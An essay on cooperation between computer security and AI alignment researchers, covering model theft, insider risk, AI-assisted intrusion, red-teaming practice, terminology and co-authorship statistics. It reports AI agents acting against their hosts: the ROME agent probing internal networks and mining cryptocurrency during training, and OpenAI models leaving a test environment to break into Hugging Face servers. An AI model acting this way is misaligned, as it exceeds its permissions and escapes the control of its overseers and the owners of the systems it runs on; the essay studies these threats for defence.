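# How security and AI alignment researchers can work together on shared threats

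## The two communities and the threats they share

Computer security research is the study of how attackers break into computer systems and how defenders keep them out. Its practitioners assume an intelligent adversary, somebody who looks for the weak point and tries another when the first one holds. AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. The two fields grew up apart, and for a long time neither lost much by it. They now share at least four problems: theft of AI models, insiders at the companies that build them, break-ins that AI models assist or carry out, and AI agents that act against the computers hosting them. (An agent is a model that can run programs and use other software to carry out a task in many steps, often with nobody watching each one.)

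### Two ideas of failure

Security research grew out of shared computers. In the 1960s and 1970s, people with different clearances began to work on the same military machines, and the US government paid teams to try to break the separation between users, which they usually did. Security researchers now use the term "red team" for a group that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The internet then exposed computers to many real attackers. Security researchers today work at universities, software companies, specialist firms, banks and intelligence agencies. The academics publish at conferences such as the USENIX Security Symposium, but many of the others never publish because their employers and clients don't want them to. A good result is either a previously unknown flaw, with a demonstration that it can be exploited, or a defence that makes a whole kind of flaw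 impossible. Whoever finds a flaw is expected to practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time.

Alignment research is younger than security research and started closer to philosophy. Francis Rhys Ward, introducing the field in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), described its classic work as decision theory and game theory about the goals of powerful AI systems. Ward listed its main groups as DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and two Berkeley institutes, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Oxford institute has since closed, and much of the work now happens inside AI companies, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Alignment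 researchers publish at machine learning conferences and on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a post can count for as much as a paper. A good result used to be an argument that exposed a failure nobody had considered. Good results are now increasingly experimental, such as a measurement of how often a model deceives its users or a training method that makes it do so less often.

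Ward's example of an alignment failure is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to do that. The robot misbehaves because its designers specified the wrong goal, not because anyone attacked it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that systems that learn their goals in training can fail too. Models trained much as today's are could learn to act deceptively because deception earns a higher reward, and could end up with goals that people would find very undesirable. Some writers, including Educated Guesswork in an introduction for policy makers, use "safety" for misbehaviour that arises without an adversary and "security" for the adversarial kind.

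Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a text from the circle around MIRI, treats security and alignment problems as closely related. Security researchers face intelligent opponents who find creative ways to exploit flaws in a defence, and alignment researchers face systems that may be smarter than their designers and may find ways to optimise that nobody foresaw. The comparison works well for a finished system that has gone wrong but less well for training, because the process that gives a system one goal rather than another is not an opponent looking for flaws. A researcher who treats it as one may guard against the wrong thing. The part of alignment research closest to security work is therefore AI control, which covers measures meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Control researchers assume that training has produced a misaligned system and ask what that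 system could do.

The two groups also work differently. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda written by people from RAND, Redwood Research and several security companies, describes machine learning researchers as knowing how models behave and thinking in terms of evaluations, benchmarks and scaling laws. Security practitioners take a particular system apart and prove its weakness by exploiting it. Both approaches matter for a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. According to the agenda, if either group is missing, the threat model may be too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate how threats will change.

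### The four threats

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model consists of, and whoever copies them can run the model. The thief may be an employee. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 2,000 documents of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing AI Secrets for China Startup* (2026). Ding took hardware designs and software, not weights, but an employee with access to weights could steal them the same way. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could protect itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, but would need at least five years and government help to hold off a state with a billion-dollar budget. Neither group of researchers can deal with this threat alone. Security researchers could protect the files well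 without knowing which of a company's many partly trained models would be dangerous if stolen. If alignment researchers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone who copies the weights can undo that work by retraining the model.

Capability extraction is a related but separate threat from weight theft. It normally means training a second model on the first one's answers without taking its weights, so securing the weights does not help. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, as reported in IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026).

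Insider risk is the danger from a person or AI agent that already has legitimate access. In a recent case that involved no AI, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture talk about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, drew the conventional lesson that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. Security teams already manage this risk in people by checking their finances, foreign contacts and travel, and by requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions. An agent has no finances or travel to check. Gekker and colleagues point out that the second-person rule is also weaker if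 both the actor and the reviewer are agents, because models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. A security team without alignment colleagues could easily overlook this weakness. Alignment researchers tend to watch the model, and could miss the engineer who has permission to change how it is trained.

Model-enabled intrusion is a break-in to computer systems by people using an AI model or by an AI agent acting on its own. HackingPassion's *AI-Security* briefly describes a case from May 2026, when Google caught a criminal group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool and had an attack ready to use against thousands of targets. Security researchers who examine such an attack from the victim's side see the traffic and the malicious code, but not what the attackers asked the model for or why it complied. Alignment researchers can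 measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but refusal rates are little help in judging whether the assistance a model did give made any difference to a real attack. That judgment takes someone who knows how attacks run and where they usually stall.

The last threat is an AI agent that acts against the system hosting it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on the training of an agent model called ROME, gives an unusually clear example. Engineers convened early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall was reporting a burst of violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security incident, either a configuration error or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers then matched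 the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to generate this traffic, and its tasks did not require it.

The firewall records alone pointed to the wrong culprit. The training curves had shown nothing, so a team that watched only those would have had no reason to look. Whether the agent had a settled goal of its own remains open. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of training by reward, and the logs show only that the agent started the actions. The answer matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to retrain the model or only tighten its permissions, though it may not matter much to the people who own the servers.

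Gekker and colleagues' definition of this threat reflects their security background. They describe an attacker, either a person or another AI, who directs the AI system against its host. They add in a note that most of the same work would help if a model began to attack with nobody directing it. An alignment researcher would probably have put that case first. Both fields can still agree on the practical conclusion that an agent combines the broad access of an insider with the scale of an outside attack, whereas security methods usually assume either many users with few rights or a few trusted users with many.

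All four threats are expertise gaps, problems that need two kinds of knowledge which few people or organisations hold together.

### Early contact

Alignment researchers were borrowing from security well before agents caused incidents. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the strongest early claim in his essay "Security and Alignment", where he argued that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, part of a 2023 series from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with a long-standing security community, gives two reasons. An AI system that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. And if a serious failure could arise by itself in an advanced system, an adversary will probably cause it on purpose first.

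The first reason is hard to dispute, but it supports only half of the equation, because many security problems have nothing to do with what a model has learned. The second is a forecast, and the ROME episode is a fair test of it. No adversary engineered that agent's behaviour, but criminals had been mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers for years, which is presumably why the firewall could recognise the traffic. So adversaries did mine cryptocurrency this way first, and a defence built against them caught the agent.

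Christiano advised researchers in each field to understand the other's goals better, and alignment researchers not to avoid a question just because it sounds like security.

However, "security mindset" was the phrase that stuck. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which a security professional tries to convince a philanthropist that writing secure software is a subject of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later illustrated the idea with passwords. An ordinarily careful designer encrypts the password file, while a designer with a security mindset assumes that somebody will read the file anyway and stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that is of little use to a reader. The lesson for alignment was to stop hoping that a system will never reach the situation in which it fails.

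The 2022 forum post *Security Mindset* collects lessons from a practitioner who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000. Some of the advice is directly usable, such as requiring development teams to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way someone could misuse it. One client received the same finding every year because its programmers kept blocking the latest attack without repairing the underlying fault. In the practitioner's experience, the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was whether its leaders rewarded people for preventing them. The practitioner found lasting fixes for only about 80% of the kinds of flaw in web applications, often by taking dangerous abilities away from programmers, and doubted that AI researchers would accept similar limits. These are one person's recollections, without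 supporting data, but alignment researchers had few other ways to get this kind of knowledge, and one commenter remarked on how little writing tried to bridge the two fields.

Not everyone on the forums thought AI developers needed the lesson. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes a more relaxed expectation, which it attributes to Christiano among others, that developers will solve these problems by default because they cannot build useful AI otherwise. The practitioner's experience gives some reason to doubt this. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions in fines, but its share price soon recovered, even though customers had borne much of the harm.

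*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI, looked at schemes in which one model helps supervise another. If the supervising model has exploitable flaws, training may push the supervised model to exploit them. The likelihood depends on how capable the supervised model is and how much information it has about its supervisor. An alignment method can therefore have a security problem even when there is no human attacker.

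### Why the question became urgent

Until about 2025, most of this was argument by analogy, because few AI systems could act on a computer network. Then companies gave agents access to code, internal tools and live infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues list this access as one of three changes behind the new field of AI security, along with the rising value of models as targets and the use of AI in attack and defence. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

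In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a large-scale cyberattack in which a model did much of the work. Conduction's *This is going to hurt* treats this case as the first in a series of incidents. The ROME paper appeared in December. In July 2026 two OpenAI models left their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported. By November California was suing OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No court has yet tested that count. Still, the dispute has shifted over five years from whether such incidents could happen to how often they happen and who is responsible.

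### What cooperation can mean

The easiest way for security and alignment researchers to cooperate is to read each other's papers. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) shows what can come of it. It compares prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, with memory corruption, an old problem in conventional software, on the grounds that both give the attacker broad freedom to write any valid input. It also compares training models to refuse harmful requests with the way engineers added security to internet routing after the fact. Reading requires no trust between the two groups, but neither can tell from reading alone whether it has understood the other.

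When researchers from the two communities meet in person, they can correct each other. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by FAR.AI, speakers from RAND and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) explained to an AI safety audience why the most advanced models need protecting. Joint projects allow more correction because participants have to agree on a threat model or attack a system together, so a disagreement that a polite audience would let pass will delay the work.

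Sharing information about incidents requires even more of companies, which must disclose facts that could embarrass them or help a competitor. In other industries, firms in the same sector share security information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), and Gekker and colleagues suggest one for AI. It would have to accept training logs as well as the usual intrusion records, because it could not have identified what happened in the ROME case from intrusion records alone.

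The closest form of cooperation is a shared institution with staff from both fields, its own budget and the right to examine systthat neither group could access alone. It might also have to bring in safety engineers, the other community in Ward's comparison. They study hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it, so they can start their analysis before anyone has settled whether there is an adversary.

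## Measuring how far apart the communities are

Nobody appears to have directly measured the distance between security research and alignment research. There are studies of neighbouring groups: AI safety researchers and AI ethicists, red teams that attack AI models and red teams that attack computer networks, and the universities, companies and nonprofits within AI safety. In these studies, "AI safety" covers alignment research together with work on misuse, robustness and understanding how models work. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This research is indirect evidence of whether security and alignment need bringing together, and some of it is weaker than the headline figures make it look.

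### What researchers can count

The usual measure is co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses it because people who write a paper together have worked together, whereas a citation is a noisy signal of collaboration. Co-authorship misses collaborations that don't produce a paper, which is a serious omission in security, where many practitioners never publish.

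Citations can show that researchers in one community read the other's work, even if they never meet. They are hard to interpret, since researchers also cite work to criticise it, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. Shared venues are easy to count, but two groups can publish at the same conference for years without attending each other's sessions. Comparing methods takes more work, because someone has to read the papers and record what each community did, but it comes closest to what the organiser of a joint project needs to know.

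A newer approach uses a language model to read the papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and had a model score how much each one discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

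Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the lowest engagement score went to any paper that never addressed the other field. A paper proposing a better fairness metric, for example, has no particular reason to mention models that deceive their developers. It would be easier to interpret the 95.4% if we knew how often papers in other specialisms discuss neighbouring ones. I would guess that they rarely do in almost any specialism.

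### The missing baseline

Co-authorship figures have the same problem, but their baseline is easy to calculate. If a study of security and alignment researchers finds that 17% of collaborations include people from both groups, whether that is low depends on how large the two groups are.

*A Simple Model for Measuring Homophily* (2015), a University at Albany course handout, derives the share of mixed pairs to expect if pairs form at random. Homophily is the tendency to associate with people of one's own group. Suppose a share p of authors work in security and the rest, 1 − p, in alignment. The chance that the first member of a random pair works in security and the second in alignment is p(1 − p). The opposite order is equally likely, so a share 2p(1 − p) of all pairs should include one author from each field. Only a share well below that is evidence of separation.

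| Share of authors in security | Pairs that cross at random | What 17% observed would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Strong separation |
| 70% | 42% | Strong separation |
| 90% | 18% | Practically none |
| 95% | 9.5% | More mixing than chance |

The 90% row is worth examining because security is probably much larger than alignment. In 1,000 two-person collaborations there are 2,000 places, and alignment researchers fill 200 of them if everyone collaborates equally often. If 17% of the collaborations are between the two fields, 170 of those 200 places are in mixed pairs. Alignment researchers would then have 85% of their collaborations with security researchers, so they would hardly be isolated, even though 83% of all collaborations stay within one field.

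The choice of conferences determines p. Adding one large security conference to the sample can make the same alignment researchers look better or worse integrated, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### The nearest measured pair: safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To analyze collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

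In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller still report the headline figure as "over 80%" in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026.

Slightly more than half of the 4,564 authors are "mixed", meaning that their papers contain keywords from both lists. How the count treated them matters a good deal, and the three percentages offer some evidence. If 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay inside safety, there are 2.77 safety pairs for every pair that crosses between the communities. By the same reasoning, there are 2.14 ethics pairs for every crossing pair. So 4.92 of every 5.92 pairs, or 83.1%, stay inside one community. The figures fit exactly if every collaboration in the count joins two people who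 are each classed as either safety or ethics, with no third category.

But under the paper's definition, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper's keywords would make at least one of them mixed. The collaborations between the two communities must therefore come from a looser sorting, presumably one that put mixed authors on whichever side they leaned towards.

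Safety and ethics researchers collaborate less than chance would predict, however the mixed authors are counted. With only the 1,233 purely safety and 1,003 purely ethics authors, random mixing would make 49.5% of pairs cross between the two groups. Counting every mixed author as safety would make it 34%, counting every one as ethics would make it 39%, and no split can give more than 50%. The observed 17% is between a third and a half of what random mixing would produce.

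It is harder to say how much less, because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the papers they wrote. People who write a paper together share its keywords, so this method tends to put collaborators in the same group. It would find some homophily with any two topics, such as speech recognition and image recognition. Roytburg and Miller compared their figures with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, which accounts for group size but doesn't remove this circularity.

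### The people in between

The study is also known for claiming that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but its detailed results are about authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

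When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of researchers were still on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the usual pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few prolific people work with many others. Links between any two groups in such a network would seem to depend on those people, so the concentration doesn't show that safety and ethics rely unusually heavily on a few go-betweens.

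The removal test has the same weakness. After Roytburg and Miller deleted the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 5% of those left fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. In their table, the share fell further in both random comparisons, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels and from 77.0% to 18.3% with randomly rewired links. This contradicts their statement that connectivity fell far faster than in the random comparisons.

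The change in homophily, the share of collaborations inside one community, is better evidence. Deleting 100 authors raised it from 83.1% to 85.8%, and deleting 400, about 9% of the network, raised it to 90.7%. The larger deletion therefore cut the share of collaborations between communities by nearly half. Well-connected authors do seem to collaborate across communities more than others, so an organiser should worry about losing them.

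The two fields look less separate when measured by co-authorship distance. 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But ethics researchers are also scattered among themselves. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly nearer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within the two fields is no longer statistically significant.

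Separation also does not show that two fields have incompatible goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that Roytburg and Miller's work is good evidence that the communities are insular, but cannot settle whether the ideals behind the communities' research are in tension. Some distance may be healthy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that forcing the communities to merge could dilute independent lines of inquiry, and they prefer to connect the two fields through shared problems.

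### Would security look the same?

Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap between AI safety and AI ethics to separate conferences, funding and university departments. Security also has its own conferences, funding and departments, which is reason to expect a similar gap between security and alignment.

The safety–ethics divide may have a different cause, though. Many ethicists argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI harms today, and some safety researchers find the ethicists' proposals too vague to implement. Security and alignment researchers mostly don't disagree in this way about what matters, so a joint workshop might achieve more for them than for safety and ethics researchers. It might also achieve less if the two groups see no reason to attend.

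Roytburg and Miller's sorting also splits security research, counting researchers who attack models as part of AI safety but leaving out those who protect the servers the models run on. Their instructions to the language model exclude papers on protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats. Yet their safety keywords include prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) and red-teaming, and one of their twelve conferences is devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws a similar line. Its definition of AI safety includes securing highly capable systems, but none of the ten venues it covers is a security conference.

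The limited evidence from the security side suggests that the gap is narrow for research on attacks against models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and about a fifth of them fell under "Generative AI Safety". These conferences therefore publish work on topics that both communities study, but alignment researchers may not have written any of those papers.

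Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 review articles on AI security and privacy from leading security venues and sorted the works they cited into attacks and defences. Of the 1,162 works sorted, 629 had appeared at AI venues and only 279 at security venues. This is a rough measure, but security researchers who write about AI evidently read the AI literature. Nobody has counted how often AI researchers cite security work, and the reviews cover subjects such as data leakage and inputs designed to fool a classifier, which are fairly distant from the question of what goals a model has learned.

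Zhang also found that, among the cited papers, attacks outnumbered defences by 2.10 to 1 at security venues and by 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, defences were slightly ahead, while USENIX Security had 3.5 attacks for each defence. Computer vision conferences, which are also AI venues, leaned even further towards attacks, so the difference is not simply between the two communities. A mixed team with a new defence to publish may still want to consider these ratios when choosing a venue.

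Existing techniques would be enough for a direct study. It could sample authors from the main security conferences and from alignment conferences and web forums, label each person by work published before a certain date, and count only collaborations after that date. Labelling people by earlier work removes the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's method. The study should also count collaborations separately for each year, with a new baseline each time, because the groups are changing size quickly. Silva and Oduro found that AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers at their ten venues in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. If mixed papers increased after a new joint programme, part of the rise might only reflect the growth of one field.

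### A map of AI safety from 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by two social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in AI safety without dividing the field by subject. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% were affiliated with more than one institution across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career.

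The students also calculated how strongly institutions preferred partners of their own type, such as other universities or other companies. They used a scale that accounts for the mixing expected by chance, where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete sorting. The result was 0.087, which suggests that collaboration between sectors is normal in AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the exceptions, as they produced the most papers but collaborated less with other institutions.

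The map has limits. A single connected network forms easily when papers average nine or more authors, since one shared author is enough to join two large teams. The students picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking them against reading lists such as LessWrong's "best of" page and a Harvard syllabus, so they mapped what insiders regard as the canon. A commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowships draw mentors from universities and companies, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger and less selective set of papers.

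For security, the map is mainly useful for suggesting who connects separate groups. If the pattern holds, they will be people who have moved from one kind of employer to another, so an organiser could look for alignment researchers who used to work in security, or the reverse. The map has no separate category for security researchers, so it doesn't show how many such people exist.

### How two kinds of red team work

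The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two communities is a review of papers on red-teaming. Carnegie Mellon researchers recorded which stages of an engagement were covered in each of 99 papers on red-teaming AI systems and 69 on red-teaming conventional computer systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results.

In a conventional engagement, the red team and the system's owner first agree on the scope, the adversary to imitate and the legal limits. The team then scans the target, identifies its vulnerabilities, breaks in and reports to the owner. None of the 99 papers in the AI group reported the preliminary agreement, the scanning, the vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software, though all of them described an attack on an AI component. The conventional group covered more of the stages, but none of its papers described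 such an attack.

The two groups also had their own researchers, conferences and resources and worked mostly independently, though *From Firewalls to Frontiers* doesn't count the authors or venues they shared. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a blog post by Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, reports from the review that 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct prompt attacks and that 8 reported responsible disclosure. Elsewhere the post puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%, which doesn't match the 93 of 99, so I would not rely on its numbers.

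The contrast of all against none is partly a product of how the review sorted the papers. If a conventional red team broke into a company through its chatbot and published the results, a reviewer could easily file the paper under AI. Academics who attack a model on their own computers also have no owner to negotiate with. And the review covers only published work, which leaves out much of what conventional red teams do. The finding about scanning and vulnerability analysis is harder to explain away. It suggests that the AI researchers usually started with the model and didn't ask whether the system around it offered an easier way in. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, and they call for teams with several kinds of expertise.

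Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of conventional red-teaming. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of these is not imitating a real adversary. Conventional red teams also have tools, contracts and disclosure procedures that AI researchers would otherwise have to invent. In one case, researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

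In return, AI researchers would bring knowledge of failures that have no simple patch. More than a decade of work has not solved the problem of inputs that fool image classifiers. Security has a few problems like this, such as the Spectre flaws in processors, but security researchers usually expect to fix a flaw with a small change to the code.

Opponents of a merger reply that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They also argue that borrowed structures would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that AI and other software face the same attackers, even if the systems differ, and that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe as a whole.

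That answer works well for human attackers, but less well when the AI system is itself the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this case to insider threats, and in 2025 they thought it posed very little risk. That judgment looks dated now that OpenAI models have broken into Hugging Face's servers, in July 2026. A conventional red team profiles an attacker from records of what similar attackers have done, and there are still few such records for misaligned agents. For now, alignment researchers would have to supply much of the profile.

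## Agreeing on terms and a common threat model

Security teams already know how to write threat models, and a profile of a misaligned agent would belong in one. But alignment researchers can't simply send them a paragraph to include, because the two groups share many terms and use several of them differently. They could agree on a sentence and still disagree about what it commits them to.

### The same words in two fields

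| Word | Usual sense in security | Usual sense in alignment research | Likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing accidental harm | Preventing serious harm from AI, sometimes including deliberate misuse | Security staff assume someone else is covering misuse |
| Security | Protecting systems from attackers | Protecting model weights and servers; in policy debates, national security | A "security" project turns out to be about geopolitics |
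| Threat | An actor or event that could compromise a system | Any danger from AI | A list of "threats" names no actor |
| Hazard | Rare; borrowed from safety engineering | Often a dangerous ability of a model | An ability counts as a hazard even where nothing could come of it |
| Alignment | Often just a model's refusal of harmful requests | Pursuing what developers and users intend | A model that refuses well passes for aligned |
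| Control | Any single safeguard, such as a password rule | Keeping an AI system from serious harm even if it is misaligned | "We have controls" sounds like a plan for misaligned models |

The term "control" probably causes the most confusion. A company can have hundreds of controls in the auditor's sense and no plan for a misaligned model. Gekker and colleagues note that even within AI research, the word can mean either the whole problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for very advanced ones. "Alignment" can also mean two things, alignment with one user's wishes or with society's values. An agent that sabotages a competitor at its user's request is aligned only in the first sense.

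Terms can also change meaning when one field borrows them from another. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) points out that a conventional red team tests whether an organisation notices and responds to a staged attack. AI developers adopted the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then retraining it, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to stress testing. A customer who hears that a company has "red-teamed" its product may believe somebody tested the company's defences.

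These habits affect what people work on. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models, and none of the five referred to the security of AI. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems. Makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Anyone who wants both safety and security should probably ask for each explicitly.

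Gekker and colleagues list a shared taxonomy among their cost-effective priorities. They suggest a regularly updated glossary that records rival definitions and who uses them, and they want someone to test whether the definitions improve readers' understanding. They warn against standardising too early, since some disputes about words are really disputes about assumptions, which a standard definition would hide.

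### Where a misaligned agent fits

Other writers have gone beyond defining terms and proposed how safety and security relate. Three of these proposals are worth testing on an agent that behaves like an attacker without outside direction. The ROME agent appeared to do this when it probed an internal network during training.

Qi and colleagues offer a joint framework. In it, safety means preventing harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They compare the two fields' objectives, threat models, ways of framing problems, and rules on governance and liability. The difference in framing is the easiest to state exactly. Let d be the design of a system, x a situation it may meet, and L(d, x) the resulting harm. Safety work usually looks for the design with the lowest average harm, weighting each situation by how often it occurs:

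minimise over d: E[L(d, x)]

Security work assumes that someone will find the worst situation and bring it about:

minimise over d: max over x of L(d, x)

A failure that happens by accident once in a million runs adds very little to the average harm per run, unless the failure is enormously harmful. But an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

A misaligned agent fits neither formula well. It partly controls x, so an average over past situations may badly understate the danger. But it will choose whatever serves its own goal, which may not be the most harmful option. If the team has listed everything the agent can do, the harm can't exceed the security maximum. Planning for the worst case is therefore sound, though it may take a lot of resources and make the agent less useful.

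Qi and colleagues put "rogue AIs" under safety, but add that safety work increasingly needs adversarial threat models. Combining a safety objective with a security method in this way gives something much like AI control. The word "outsiders" is difficult to apply because it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the model, the company's servers are part of its surroundings, and an agent that damages them has caused a safety failure. If the system is the whole network, the same agent is an insider, and the damage is a security failure. Alignment researchers tend to draw the boundary around the model and security teams around the network, so they could classify the ROME incident differently.

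Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, prefer a sharp distinction based on intent, in which safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attack. They illustrate it with a message from Alice to Bob. If the only problem is noise, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob can recalculate it to see whether anything has changed. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The example is a good explanation of why the two fields have different tools.

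Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem, and their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. In the same illustration, their distinction would lead a team to use a checksum against a misaligned agent, even though an agent that can change a record may also be able to change its checksum. Investigators also learn intent last, and in the ROME case it is still unknown. A more useful question for choosing tools would be whether the source of the harm adapts to the safeguards, because a team can often observe that without settling anything about the agent's mind.

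Khlaaf places threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment. The risk of a hazard depends on how likely and how severe the resulting harm is. A threat is one kind of hazard, an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this scheme, an agent's ability to switch off its own monitoring is a hazard, whether a bug, a criminal or the agent's own goal eventually causes it to do so. Of the three proposals, this one handles the ROME incident best because analysts can start work before they settle the cause.

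Alignment researchers may dislike Khlaaf's treatment of alignment as a requirement, a statement of what a system should do. Khlaaf argues that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car may be required to change lanes before a turn, but it also needs a separate safety rule against forcing other drivers to brake or swerve hard. Someone who includes society's values in "alignment" could answer that an aligned car would already avoid this. Khlaaf responds that somebody still has to assess a system's risks, however good the intentions behind it.

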